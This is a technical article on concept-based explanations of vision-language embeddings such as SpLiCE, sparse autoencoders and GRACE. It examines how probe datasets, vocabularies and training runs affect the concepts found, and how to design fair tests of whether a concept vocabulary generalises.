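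The Waterbirds dataset gives a more precise test, because its makers pasted birds onto land and water backgrounds and so controlled how often each combination occurs. In the training images, landbirds are mostly on land and waterbirds mostly on water. The validation and test images are much more balanced. "Bamboo" was the top concept for landbirds in training, and its weights follow this design:

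| Class | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 0.0196 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Waterbirds | 0.0007 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

The weight of "bamboo" for landbirds roughly halves between the training and test images. Comparing landbirds with waterbirds is more informative because it shows that the link between bird and background almost disappears. The weight is 28 times as high for landbirds as for waterbirds in the training images, but only 1.25 times as high in the test images.

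Bhalla and colleagues also measured the distance between whole histograms. For landbirds, it was 0.0182 between training and test but 0.005 between validation and test. If these distances use the same scale as the weights above, "bamboo" alone accounts for about 28% of the squared distance between training and test.

The shortcut also affected predictions. A classifier trained on SpLiCE's weights correctly classified 98% of landbirds on land but only 48% of waterbirds on land. Removing the influence of "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and phrases containing "forest" raised accuracy to 60% for waterbirds on land and lowered it by only one percentage point for landbirds on land. The classifier had therefore relied on the shortcut seen in the histogram, although the remaining errors suggest that these words did not cover all of it.

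### One classifier, two sets of labelled images

The best-known experiment on this problem predates SpLiCE. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained a single model with two probe datasets. The model was a ResNet18, an image classifier without a text encoder, trained to recognise the 365 kinds of scene in Places365. The probe datasets were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103, both labelled with the objects and parts in each image.

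The concept labels were first used to predict the model's output. With ADE20k, the leading concepts for a hockey arena included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice-rink". With Pascal, they were "plaything" and "road". For a cornfield, ADE20k gave "field" and "plant", while Pascal gave "tire" and "dog".

The paper also uses NetDissect, which names a neuron after the labelled concept that best overlaps with the parts of images where the neuron is most active. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names from ADE20k and Pascal according to the main text, or 69 according to the appendix. For example, neuron 239 was named "pool-table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. Some neurons do respond to several unrelated concepts, but only 7 of the 69 responded strongly enough to both named concepts for this to explain the difference.

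The third method, TCAV, trains a classifier to detect a concept from the model's internal features and uses the direction the classifier learns as the concept's vector. Ramaswamy and colleagues learned two vectors for each of 32 concepts, one from ADE20k and one from Pascal. The vectors detected their concepts well within their own datasets, with an average AUC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal (guessing would give 0.5). But the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was only 0.078 according to the paper's text and 0.087 according to its figure. The 32 published values have a median of 0.078 and a mean of 0.0875, so the text probably reports the median and the figure the mean.

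Both figures are very low. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04, positive or negative, and the two "sofa" vectors had a similarity of −0.009. But low similarity doesn't prove that the vectors detect different things. A classifier's weights are almost arbitrary along directions in which the images barely vary, so two classifiers can agree on most pictures while their weights look unrelated. Testing the ADE20k vectors on Pascal's images would show how much they agree with the Pascal vectors. Comparing vectors from two halves of ADE20k would show how much of the difference is sampling noise.

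### Base rates and context

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the datasets' contents cause the differences. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's (roughly 1,200 images versus 100). A method that searches for concepts associated with cornfields therefore has far more chances to link dogs to cornfields when it uses Pascal.

Base rates can't fully explain the difference, though. Chairs appear in similar shares of ADE20k's and Pascal's images (16.7% and 13.5%), yet the two "chair" vectors had a similarity of just 0.034. The objects' surroundings also differ between the datasets. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room, so a "bed" vector learned from Pascal may respond partly to people or animals.

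Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, give direct evidence that learned vectors can pick up such associations. They trained a detector for a concept such as "horse" and collected pictures without horses that it mistook for horses. They trained a second detector using those pictures as its examples of horses. Across 148 concepts, the second detectors were 74% accurate at finding the real concept, compared with 81% for the original detectors and 50% for guessing. The vectors of the two detectors had an average similarity of 0.62.

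A detector can therefore achieve most of its usual advantage over guessing without any examples of the concept. Some of this advantage may come from visual similarity, as between a cow and a horse, rather than from context. But if detectors rely on whatever tends to accompany a concept, datasets that show the concept in different surroundings will produce different vectors.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also estimated how much of the model any explanation based on each dataset could capture. They retrained the model's last layer on each probe dataset to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of them on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, even though it could use all the visual features rather than a list of concepts. They recommend using probe images that resemble the model's training data.

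### What a fixed text dictionary changes

SpLiCE avoids the problems that come from learning concepts from labelled images. As long as the vocabulary stays the same, the same words are available for ADE20k and Pascal, and the atom for "dog" is identical for both because it is a text embedding. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that probing with labelled data can find only concepts that researchers were already looking for. A vocabulary of 15,000 words greatly loosens that limit but doesn't remove it.

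Base rates still affect the histograms, as they should, because Pascal contains more dogs. Centring and context also still matter. The text encoder learned the meaning of "dog" from captioned pictures, so the "dog" atom may include some of what usually surrounds dogs on the web. This bias is the same for every dataset, which makes comparisons fairer but the bias harder to notice.

Nobody seems to have repeated the ADE20k and Pascal comparison using CLIP and a fixed text dictionary, so the size of these remaining effects is unknown.

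### Telling a dataset effect from a model effect

Camels would make a good test case, because both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet have a class for them. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Shrink the ImageNet pictures to 32 by 32 pixels, so that resolution can't cause the difference.
2. Decompose both sets with the same encoder, vocabulary, averages and penalty, and compare the frequency of "desert".
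3. Label the background of each picture by eye, without looking at the decompositions.
4. Repeat the comparison on samples with the same proportion of desert backgrounds.
5. Repeat it with other centring sets, such as CC12M or the two camel sets combined.

Suppose SpLiCE returns "desert" for 80% of camels in a desert and 20% of camels elsewhere, in both datasets. If 70% of the camel pictures in one dataset and 30% in the other show deserts, the frequencies of "desert" will be 62% and 38%. In samples with equal numbers of desert and other backgrounds, both frequencies will be 50%, so the original gap was a dataset effect. The 20% of camels outside deserts that still get "desert" suggest a model effect or a gap in the vocabulary. Running a second encoder on the same pictures would help separate these two causes.

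If the gap remains after matching, the datasets may differ in an unlabelled property, such as lighting or how closely the photographer framed the animal. If the gap appears with only one centring set, it doesn't support a safe conclusion about the images or the model.

Small samples can also produce differences by chance. To estimate this uncertainty with a bootstrap, a researcher can draw a new sample of the same size from the images, with replacement, and compute the concept's frequency. They repeat this 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of results. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class. If 24 of the 50 monarch butterfly images show purple flowers, the range is roughly 34% to 62%. For the 70 of CIFAR-100's 600 pictures of women, it is about 9% to 14%.

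The bootstrap assumes the images are independent, but CelebA has about 20 photographs of each person, so it would be better to resample people than photographs. With 15,000 concepts, some large differences will also occur by chance, so it is safer to pick interesting concepts using half of the images and measure their frequencies on the other half.

Canizales and colleagues use a similar split to check whether their explanations are stable. They list the most frequent explanations in each half, then divide the number of explanations that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. If two top-five lists share four entries, the result is 4/6, or 0.67. They found the leading explanations stable in most cases. But both halves come from the same dataset, so a high score can't rule out a dataset effect.

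### Checking the weights without images

Another way to look for a model effect is to examine the encoder's weights, as Gentile and colleagues do with a method called SITH. Each attention head in the image encoder has a matrix that determines what information the head can pass on. SITH splits this matrix into separate directions and describes each one with a few words. One head in the model they studied had directions for materials such as steel, paper and glass. An earlier method, TextSpan, describes heads by how they respond to a set of images, so a concept missing from those images can lead to a wrong description. SITH avoids this problem because it doesn't run any images through the model.

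Gentile and colleagues call the method data-free, but it still subtracts an average embedding computed from CC12M's images, and it needs a word list.

In another test, on Waterbirds, a language model picked out the directions whose words concerned backgrounds or locations, and the researchers set these directions to zero. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing the same number of random directions instead lowered it to 45.1%. The encoder's weights therefore contain background information that affects its predictions.

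For the kimono pictures, a direction described by both "kimono" and "doll" would be evidence that the encoder associates the two. SITH's word-selection algorithm favours related words, so it would be worth checking that the pair still appears without that preference. Finding no such direction would be weaker evidence that the encoder doesn't associate them, because the analysis covers only the attention heads in the last four layers. The researcher can't tell from the weights how often a concept occurs in a dataset, so they would still need to look at the pictures.

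## Dictionaries learned from data, and how well they carry over

A fixed word list can describe only the concepts it has words for, so another approach learns directions from a large set of embeddings and looks for names afterwards. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) did this for CLIP and then used the same directions on several datasets. A dictionary learned this way can include concepts that have no short name, but only if they occur in the training images.

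### Learning directions, then naming them

Rao and colleagues' main experiments use a CLIP ResNet-50, whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers. Their method has four steps:

1. Embed the images in CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web pictures. The captions aren't needed.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the embeddings. Its encoder E turns an embedding a into 8,192 activations h, and its decoder D rebuilds the embedding from them:

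   h = ReLU(Ea), â = Dh

Training the sparse autoencoder (SAE) minimises ‖Dh − a‖² + λ‖h‖₁. Each unit is then named after the word whose text embedding is most similar to its column of D, chosen from the 20,000 most common English words. For each new dataset, the SAE stays fixed and a sparse linear classifier is trained on the activations.

The loss in step 2 has the same two parts as SpLiCE's objective, but here training also adjusts the dictionary, and the encoder computes all the weights in one pass.

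In SpLiCE, a word missing from the vocabulary changes the decomposition, because other words have to take its place, whereas in an SAE it changes only a unit's label. Suppose an SAE unit has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the vocabulary has "dog" at (1, 0) and "beach" at (0, 1). The unit is named "beach" because that word is closer to its direction. Adding "beach dog" at (0.707, 0.707) changes the name to "beach dog", but the unit still responds to the same pictures.

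Rao and colleagues found two units both named "bridge". When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each unit got the name that matched its type of bridge. When they instead removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with famous bridges of the matching types. A reader who saw only "lisbon" would probably think the model had recognised the city.

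### Do the units keep their meaning?

Rao and colleagues searched ImageNet, Places365, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for the images that most activated each unit, to show that the units work on other data. The images fitted the units' names well. For example, the images for the "asleep" unit showed sleeping animals of different species. However, the published examples come from units whose directions were especially close to their names.

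A user study sampled units more evenly, covering 15 SAE units, five each from those with the best, middle and worst match between direction and name. The 22 participants, recruited internally, saw the top four images from each of three datasets. They found the SAE units more consistent than single coordinates of the CLIP embedding, but the worst-matching units did poorly. Those five came from the bottom 2,000 of the 8,192 units, so a sizeable part of the dictionary may have no clear meaning.

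Both tests use only the strongest activations, so they would not detect that a unit responding most strongly to sleeping cats could also respond, more weakly, to any cat on a sofa. Rao and colleagues give a similar example of a "plane" unit that contributes to recognising an airport terminal. Sampling pictures from the whole range of activations would give a better idea of how often the name is right.

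They also compared the units with human labels for 102 scene attributes. They scored each method by dividing the number of attributes in both the prediction and the labels by the number in either. The SAE scored 18.3%, while comparing each image with the attributes' text embeddings scored 22.0%. Learning the directions first may therefore offer no advantage when the right words are known in advance.

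On ImageNet, the classifier in step 4 gets 72.9% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for one trained on the original embeddings. A small gap is expected whatever the units are named, because 8,192 units trained to rebuild a 1,024-number embedding should preserve most of its class information.

An experiment on Waterbirds is more convincing because it relies on the names. Every training picture in this version of the dataset shows a landbird on land or a waterbird on water. Rao and colleagues limited the classifier to five units per class, then sorted those units by name. "Sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "gull" and "ducks" counted as bird concepts, while "forest", "beach" and "canoeing" were among the others.

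| Units used | Landbirds on water (%) | Waterbirds on land (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 71.3 | 57.5 |
| Bird concepts only | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| Other concepts only | 28.5 | 28.8 |

Selecting units by name separated the birds from the backgrounds well, which is evidence that the names were accurate. But the test covers only ten units, and one of the others had the puzzling name "clic".

The dictionary isn't completely independent of the test data either. Rao and colleagues trained SAEs with various settings and chose the one whose rebuilt embeddings did best on ImageNet's zero-shot test. This probably didn't matter much, since choosing a separate SAE for each dataset raised accuracy by 1.7 points on CIFAR-100 and by one point or less on the other three.

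### GRACE: fixed words with learned weights

GRACE, the method in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, lies between SpLiCE and an SAE. Its atoms are word embeddings, but it learns from training images how to weight them.

It starts with the cosine similarity between the image and every word. Near-synonyms all score highly at this point, so a small network looks at the image embedding and gives each word a gate between 0 and 1. GRACE multiplies each similarity by its gate to get a score sⱼ, then converts the scores into weights:

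wⱼ = exp(sⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)

With the published setting of τ = 0.05, small differences in score become large differences in weight. These are made-up figures for a photograph of a dog, with a vocabulary of three words:

| Word | Similarity | Gate | Score | Weight | Weight without gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.270 | 98.0% | 53.5% |
| "puppy" | 0.29 | 0.2 | 0.058 | 1.4% | 43.8% |
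| "lamp" | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.6% | 2.7% |

The gates reduce repetition in practice too. With them, the 25 leading concepts for an ImageNet class came from a median of 16 groups of related words, compared with 9 without them. But the formula never gives a weight of exactly zero, so counting GRACE's concepts requires a cut-off. With the 2,139-word video vocabulary, the 50 largest weights made up 73% of the total.

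GRACE then adds up the weighted word embeddings and applies the learned rotation described earlier. It doesn't try to match each original embedding exactly. One part of its loss requires each rebuilt embedding to be closer to its own original than to the other originals in the batch. Another part preserves the similarities between images:

‖ẐẐᵀ − ZZᵀ‖²

Each row of Z is an original embedding in the batch and each row of Ẑ is its rebuilt version, so ZZᵀ contains the similarity of every pair of originals. If two photographs' original embeddings have a similarity of 0.8, their rebuilt embeddings should too. Rotating all the rebuilt embeddings together wouldn't change this term, so the first part is needed to keep them close to the originals.

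Two further terms encourage most weights to be small and images with the same category label to have similar weights.

### Training on ImageNet, testing on flowers and food

The GRACE paper tests transfer by training the method on ImageNet and then applying it to Flowers102 and Food101 without further training. It tests EXPLAIN-R, which detects concepts from a captioning model's output, in the same way. The percentages in brackets are shares of CLIP's accuracy.

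| Dataset | CLIP | GRACE | EXPLAIN-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.92 | 48.04 (78%) | 50.77 (82%) |
| Food101 | 80.88 | 62.67 (77%) | 45.86 (57%) |
| Flowers102 | 63.39 | 32.14 (51%) | 15.51 (24%) |

GRACE keeps as much of CLIP's accuracy on food as on ImageNet, its training set, but ImageNet already includes food classes such as pizza, guacamole and ice cream. ImageNet has very few flower classes, and GRACE loses half of CLIP's accuracy on flowers.

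EXPLAIN-R's larger losses come partly from its captions. When the researchers replaced the captions with text similarities like GRACE's, its accuracy rose to 26.67% on flowers and 55.65% on food.

Another test divided ImageNet's classes into training and test classes in five ways, each chosen to minimise the overlap in concepts between the two groups. GRACE did almost as well on the unseen classes as a version trained on all the classes, according to a graph without exact figures. The paper calls this robustness to severe concept shift, which seems too strong because common concepts still occurred in both groups and all the pictures came from ImageNet. The paper also doesn't mention rebuilding the vocabulary for each split. If the words came from captions of all the classes, the vocabulary already covered the unseen ones.

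Two features of the image experiments weaken the paper's claim that GRACE's decomposition is task-agnostic. The vocabulary came from ImageNet captions, and training used ImageNet's class labels as the category labels, which directly encouraged concepts to be similar within a class and different between classes. Neither invalidates the flower and food tests, but the good results on ImageNet itself are not evidence of task independence.

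The labels may not be essential. In the video experiments, where the labels described the general activity, removing them lowered the mean average precision for predicting that activity only from 73.3% to 72.5%. Training image versions without class labels and with a general vocabulary would show whether this also holds for images.

A learned weighting also makes biases harder to trace. GRACE's leading concept for rickshaws is "tokyo". The paper treats this as a link between an object and a place, but the link could come from the test images, the encoder or the gates learned during training. SpLiCE has no gates, so there is one fewer possible cause to rule out.

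### Would another training run find the same concepts?

An SAE starts from random weights, so a second run on the same embeddings can produce a different dictionary. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) measured this difference by training five SAEs, each with 4,096 concepts, on the same SigLIP2 embeddings of MS-COCO's images and captions. They compared two dictionaries by pairing their concepts one to one so that the average similarity was as high as possible.

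This average was only 0.16, but it was 0.92 for the 512 most heavily used concepts in each run. Those 512 account for about 99% of the total activation, so Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that the core of the dictionary is stable and that the instability comes from rarely used concepts.

The two figures imply that the other 3,584 concepts have an average similarity of at most about 0.05, no better than unrelated directions would give. How much this matters depends on the dataset. Usage here means average activation, so a rare concept counts as little used even if it is essential to a few pictures. If "merganser" has an activation of 0.5 in one picture out of 10,000, and "grass" has an activation of 0.2 in a fifth of them, "grass" has 800 times the usage. So the stable core is likely to describe everyday scenes well but leave out what distinguishes one bird species from another.

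Papadimitriou and colleagues also varied the training data across seven mixtures, from mostly images to mostly text. The mixture changed which concepts the SAE found, but the most heavily used ones stayed much the same. This is encouraging, but the experiment didn't compare different image collections. An SAE trained on street scenes and one trained on satellite pictures could have much less in common.

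Two units with similar directions can still respond to different images. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether paired units behave alike by removing a unit's contribution inside the image encoder, then doing the same with its partner from another run. A pair passed if the two removals changed the encoder's output in nearly the same way.

In one layer of SigLIP, the units in 1,338 of 2,560 pairs closely matched in both the directions they add and the inputs they respond to, but only 1,057 pairs (41% of the 2,560) passed the test. Of the 640 units tested, 211 passed with their partners in all four other runs. The pass rate was 12% in one layer of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, and 70% in another layer where the dictionary was half the size. No pair passed when Li matched units to an SAE with random directions. These SAEs were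 trained on patches from only 4,000 pictures, so the figures may not apply to SAEs trained on whole-image embeddings of millions of pictures.

Some instability may be less serious because different runs can learn different directions within the same subspace. Suppose the embeddings vary within a plane, and one run learns directions at 0° and 90° while another learns 45° and 135°. Each direction has a similarity of only 0.71 to its closest match in the other run, but both pairs describe the same plane. In a large study of SAEs, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that unstable units often reflected a small subspace that recurred. In such cases, the subspace is a real property of the model, but the names of the individual units depend on the run.

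Better training could also help. Choi, Lim and colleagues (*Beyond SAEs*, 2026) generated artificial embeddings from known atoms and tested whether SAEs could recover the atoms. With 768-dimensional embeddings and equally common atoms, an ordinary SAE's directions had an average similarity to the true ones of 0.98 when there were 3,072 atoms, but 0.37 when there were 12,288. Recovery also got worse when some atoms were much rarer than others, as real concepts are.

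Their remedy, ConSDL, drops the encoder and solves for each image's weights separately, much as SpLiCE does, before each dictionary update. It recovered the atoms almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. On real vision and language models, the similarity between dictionaries from different runs was 17.6% higher than the average for six kinds of SAE, and the agreement between their weights was 35.9% higher.

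However, claims of improved stability should be checked for simpler explanations. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the reported stability of "archetypal" SAEs, which restrict where directions can lie, to starting every run from the same initial values.

### Comparing learned and supervised concepts

Two runs can produce matching concepts that no person would recognise. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* therefore compares SAEs with concept bottleneck models, which are trained on labelled concepts. Each model has a concept cone, which is the set of all weighted sums of its concept directions with non-negative weights. If an SAE has found the labelled concepts, its cone should contain the bottleneck model's directions.

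To test this, the paper rebuilds each supervised direction v from the SAE's atoms, using the same kind of penalised optimisation that SpLiCE applies to an image. Coverage is the total squared length of the rebuilt directions divided by that of the originals. R² is the share of variation in the supervised concept scores that a linear model can predict from the SAE's activations. Alignment is the average correlation between each SAE concept and its best supervised match, using both directions and activations.

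These are the results for a vision transformer (ViT), with an untrained, random SAE as a control:

| Dataset | SAE | Coverage | R² | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Trained | 0.013 | 0.763 | 0.343 |
| ImageNet | Random | 0.914 | 0.204 | 0.134 |
| CUB (birds) | Trained | 0.195 | 0.807 | 0.092 |
| CUB (birds) | Random | 0.750 | 0.707 | 0.092 |

The random SAE has far higher coverage because its atoms spread in all directions, like the random vectors in SpLiCE's control experiment, while trained atoms concentrate in the directions where the images vary.

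The paper concludes that no single measure is enough and that together the measures distinguish a trained SAE from a random one. The distinction is clear on ImageNet, but on birds the alignment scores are practically equal, and the random SAE's activations predict the supervised scores almost as well as the trained one's.

The supervised model is also an imperfect reference, because its concept scores can leak class information. A match with one of its directions is therefore weaker evidence than a match with human labels. The paper studied ResNet-50, ViT and DINOv2 models rather than CLIP, so it didn't compare learned directions with text embeddings.

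### Word list or learned directions?

| | SpLiCE | GRACE | Discover-then-Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content with no short name | Lost or split among other words | Lost or split among other words | Can have its own direction |
| Correctness of names | Text encoder links word and vector | Same, but learned gates affect the choice | Nearest word, which may be wrong |
| Role of training images | None, apart from the average | Determine the weighting | Determine which concepts exist |
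| Cost | No training, but a problem to solve for each image | Training, then one quick pass per image | Training and naming, then one quick pass per image |

An SAE's main advantage is that it can represent content that has no short name, but so far this advantage is partly theoretical. Rao and colleagues found no fine-grained concepts such as bird body parts, and they attribute this to the size and nature of CC3M. They suggest training on far more images with hundreds of thousands of concepts or more. Choi and colleagues' experiments suggest that ordinary SAEs could become less reliable as dictionaries grow, so a larger SAE might represent bird parts in one run but not in the next.

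Even in SpLiCE, where the text encoder fixes each word's vector, a word may be wrong for a particular picture. An SAE can have the same problem, and the name given to a unit may also be wrong for that unit. Low similarity between a unit and its name suggests that the name may be wrong, so a builder could leave such units unnamed instead of calling them "lisbon".

A fixed word list is safer than a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for comparing datasets, because SAEs trained separately may share only the most common concepts. Researchers who do use an SAE should apply the same trained copy to both datasets and publish its weights.

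The difference in compute depends on how many images there are. Rao and colleagues searched over 75 combinations of settings, and each training run made 200 passes over the data. That much training is worthwhile for explaining millions of images with one encoder. Switching to a new encoder means training the SAE and naming its concepts again, while SpLiCE needs only new embeddings for its 15,000 words and a new average image embedding. ConSDL loses much of the SAE's speed because it also solves a separate optimization problem for every image.

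## Designing a test of generality

A concept vocabulary can work well on the datasets its builders tried and fail on others, so anyone who calls it general should state the scope of that claim. The table lists four versions of the claim, from weakest to strongest.

| The vocabulary works | What the test changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| On these datasets | Nothing | Everything |
| On new datasets of the same kind | The photographs and their classes | Word list, image average, penalty, encoder |
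| In new domains | The kind of image, such as X-rays instead of web photographs | Word list, image average, penalty, encoder |
| With new models | The encoder | Word list, and the rules for setting the average and the penalty |

A new encoder needs new word embeddings and a new image average, so only the rules for computing them can stay fixed. The order is also approximate, because a vocabulary might work with a new encoder and still fail on X-rays.

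The original SpLiCE results mostly support the weakest claim. Bhalla and colleagues tried a second encoder, but they changed the vocabulary at the same time, from their usual 15,000 words and phrases to 10,000 single words. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran a cleaner test, using the same 5.12 million phrases with five encoders. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed within a point of each encoder's own. But their lists are far too long to read, so we can conclude little about short explanations from this result.

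### Fix the choices before looking at the data

Before looking at the test images, the tester should write a plan that specifies the word list, the sentence template for embedding the words, the photographs used to compute the image average, the penalty and the class prompts. The plan should also state which scores will be reported and how to decide which words count as class names. Publishing the plan with a date lets others check that nothing changed later.

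Looking at unlabelled test images can bias the result, and so can picking the setting with the highest test accuracy. If a tester tries ten equally good settings, and each measured accuracy has an independent random error of about one point, the best of the ten will look about 1.5 points better than it really is, on average.

Bhalla and colleagues adjusted the penalty slightly between datasets to get 5 to 20 concepts per image. This uses no labels, but it adapts the method to each test set. With one fixed penalty, close-ups might get 8 concepts and street scenes 25, and that difference would be part of the result. A tester who wants lists of equal length can report them as a second analysis.

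Yamaguchi and colleagues tried seven penalties on a sample of ImageNet's training images, chose one using a rule based on list length, and used it for all 12 datasets. The other 11 datasets are therefore fairer tests of that choice than ImageNet.

In *ConceptBasis*, Zhou and Gerych (2026) built a concept vocabulary from images of everyday objects. They divided the object classes of the THINGS collection into 1,298 for training, 278 for development and 278 for testing. A multimodal language model, Gemma 4, proposed concepts for the training images only. The researchers then merged synonyms, kept 256 concepts and froze the list, so no test class could influence it.

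The plan also needs a pass mark, because without one almost any result can be called a "minor" loss. For example, it could require that rebuilt embeddings keep 90% of CLIP's accuracy with at most 20 concepts, and that people accept at least three quarters of the concepts.

### Choose datasets that can fail for different reasons

A useful set of tests covers different kinds of label as well as different subjects. This is one possible selection:

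| Dataset | What people labelled | Weakness it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| MIT States | An object and its state | Adjectives drop out |
| MS-COCO | Several objects in a scene | Small objects drop out |
| CUB | Bird species and 312 attributes | Rare names are missing |
| Shapes3d | Colours, shapes and other properties of rendered objects | The encoder misreads unfamiliar images |
| EuroSAT | Land use seen from above | Everyday words do not fit |
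| Chest X-rays | Clinical findings | Specialist terms are missing |

The test should include some classes whose names are missing from the vocabulary. The tester can search the vocabulary for every class name and sort the classes into three groups: full name present, only a synonym or part of the name present, and neither present. Rare names are often hard for CLIP too, so each group needs its own CLIP baseline. If CLIP scores 80% on the first group and 60% on the last, and the rebuilt embeddings score 76% and 30%, they keep 95% of CLIP's accuracy on the first group but only 50% on the last, a difference that an average over all classes would hide.

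Further tests could target what was filtered out of the vocabulary. Gentile and colleagues describe SpLiCE's list as English-only, with unsafe content and some fine distinctions removed. A tester could therefore include shop signs in other languages, violent pictures, and clothes in several shades of red. Checking only whether the list contains "red" would not show whether it can distinguish the shades.

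Specialists tend to build a separate list for medical images. *MedConcept* (2026), for example, names the units of a sparse autoencoder using anatomical and disease terms, with their clinical synonyms, from the Unified Medical Language System, a large database of medical vocabulary. A general list might also work. Researchers could test this by decomposing the same X-rays with both lists and having radiologists judge the concepts without knowing which list they came from.

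A vocabulary with the right words may not be enough in a new domain. Debole and colleagues compared CLIP's concept labels with reference labels. Precision is the share of CLIP's positive labels that are correct, and recall is the share of true concepts it finds.

| Dataset | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| CUB | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Shapes3d | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Shapes3d shows simple coloured objects, and common words are enough to name its concepts. Debole and colleagues suspect that CLIP did worst on this dataset because computer renderings don't look like its training images, a problem that a larger vocabulary would not fix.

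Artificial data is still useful because the tester knows exactly what each picture contains. *Measuring What Matters* recommends it for diagnosing models, as a complement to tests on real data, because a researcher can change one factor at a time. The paper warns that absolute scores on its simplified tasks may be too optimistic.

### Why five photo collections are fewer than five tests

CIFAR-100, MIT States, CelebA, MS-COCO and ImageNet all contain photographs from the web. The encoder learned from web photographs, and the vocabulary came from their captions. If SpLiCE works on one of these datasets because its subjects are common online, it will probably work on the others for the same reason.

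A standard formula shows how much such overlap can matter. If n results are equally variable and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. With five datasets and a correlation of 0.5, that is 5/3, or about 1.7. With a correlation of 0.2 it is 2.8. Nobody has measured the correlation for these five, so the figures are only illustrations, but adding a sixth set of everyday photographs would clearly add less than its size suggests.

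Bhalla and colleagues also used two of the five datasets to help justify SpLiCE's design. They measured accuracy and reconstruction on CIFAR-100 and agreement with captions on MS-COCO, which also supplied the image average. Both datasets are better thought of as development data. Of the remaining three, CelebA contributed only two of its 40 attributes.

Within a dataset, the evidence for a claim about new classes likewise depends on how many classes the tester sampled. Adding 10,000 pictures of the same ten kinds of animal would barely strengthen the claim. The tester should therefore estimate uncertainty by resampling whole classes as well as the images within them.

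### Do the concepts match what people write?

Examples can make any method look good or bad. SpLiCE's words for curly-coated retrievers fit well. But in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026), SpLiCE returned "protester", "chimney" and "hvac" for an image of a person holding a laptop, while the paper's own method returned "laptop", "table" and "people". The paper presents six comparisons like this as evidence that SpLiCE often returns concepts that aren't in the image, but six examples in a paper about a rival method can't show how often this happens.

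Bhalla and colleagues measured correctness on a larger scale with MS-COCO's captions. They removed common function words from the captions, embedded each remaining word, and computed the Hausdorff distance between these words and SpLiCE's concepts. In its usual form, for a set of concepts A and a set of caption words B, this is

max( max over a in A of d(a, B), max over b in B of d(b, A) )

where d(a, B) is the distance from a to the closest member of B. The result is the distance of the worst-matched word on either side.

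Suppose the caption words are "dog", "runs" and "beach", and the concepts are "dog", "beach" and "flickr". Two concepts match exactly. If "flickr" is 0.6 from its closest caption word and "runs" is 0.4 from its closest concept, the score is 0.6, the larger of the two distances. A list of three concepts that were all 0.6 away would get the same score. Longer lists have more chances to include a poorly matched word, so comparisons between settings should use lists of equal length.

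Negative weights and uncentred embeddings did worse on this measure. Bhalla and colleagues mention no such loss for the vocabulary written by a language model, so the test supports their decomposition method more clearly than it supports their vocabulary. The test also uses SpLiCE's own text encoder, which places even a word and its negation close together.

A better version would average the distances instead of taking the largest, and would report distances from concepts to caption words separately from distances from caption words to concepts. A concept far from every caption word may be wrong, or it may be true but too minor for anyone to mention. A caption word far from every concept suggests that a concept is missing.

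### Asking people about the concepts

Participants in the SpLiCE user study preferred SpLiCE's concepts to those of two earlier methods, but the paper doesn't say how many people took part, and this preference doesn't show what share of the concepts were correct. The study used only 20 pictures, all from one dataset and all classified correctly by the model. It therefore can't show whether the concepts stay correct on other datasets or when the model is wrong, which is when explanations matter most.

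A tester could measure correctness more directly:

1. Draw 200 pictures at random from each dataset, including ones the model misclassifies.
2. Mix each picture's concepts with an equal number of decoys, taken from the lists of other pictures in the same dataset.
3. Ask at least three people whether each concept fits the picture, without telling them which ones are decoys.
4. Ask other people to list the main things in the picture, and count how many of these the concepts cover.

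Decoys are necessary because a word such as "pics" fits any photograph. If people accept 80% of the real concepts and 25% of the decoys, part of the 80% comes from words that would fit almost anything. The last step catches omissions, which people can easily miss when they see only a finished list.

### Comparing concepts with labels

Datasets with labelled attributes allow much larger tests. In one such test, on birds, Yamaguchi and colleagues' method reached 60.49% concept accuracy. CDM, an earlier method that needs training, reached 45.61% with the same vocabulary of 312 attributes. These accuracies are hard to interpret because Yamaguchi and colleagues don't explain how they count absent attributes. If a typical bird had 30 of the 312 attributes, a method that marked every attribute absent would be right about 90% of the time.

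Debole and colleagues avoid this problem by using the AUC, the chance that a picture with the concept scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 however rare the concept is. On CelebA, the label-free model predicted gender with an F1 score of 0.99, but its average concept AUC was 0.41, compared with 0.75 for a model trained on human labels. Some of the paper's other AUCs are as low as 0.17, far worse than guessing, so it is unclear how to read their scale. The gap between the models still shows that a model can predict well even when its concepts are poor.

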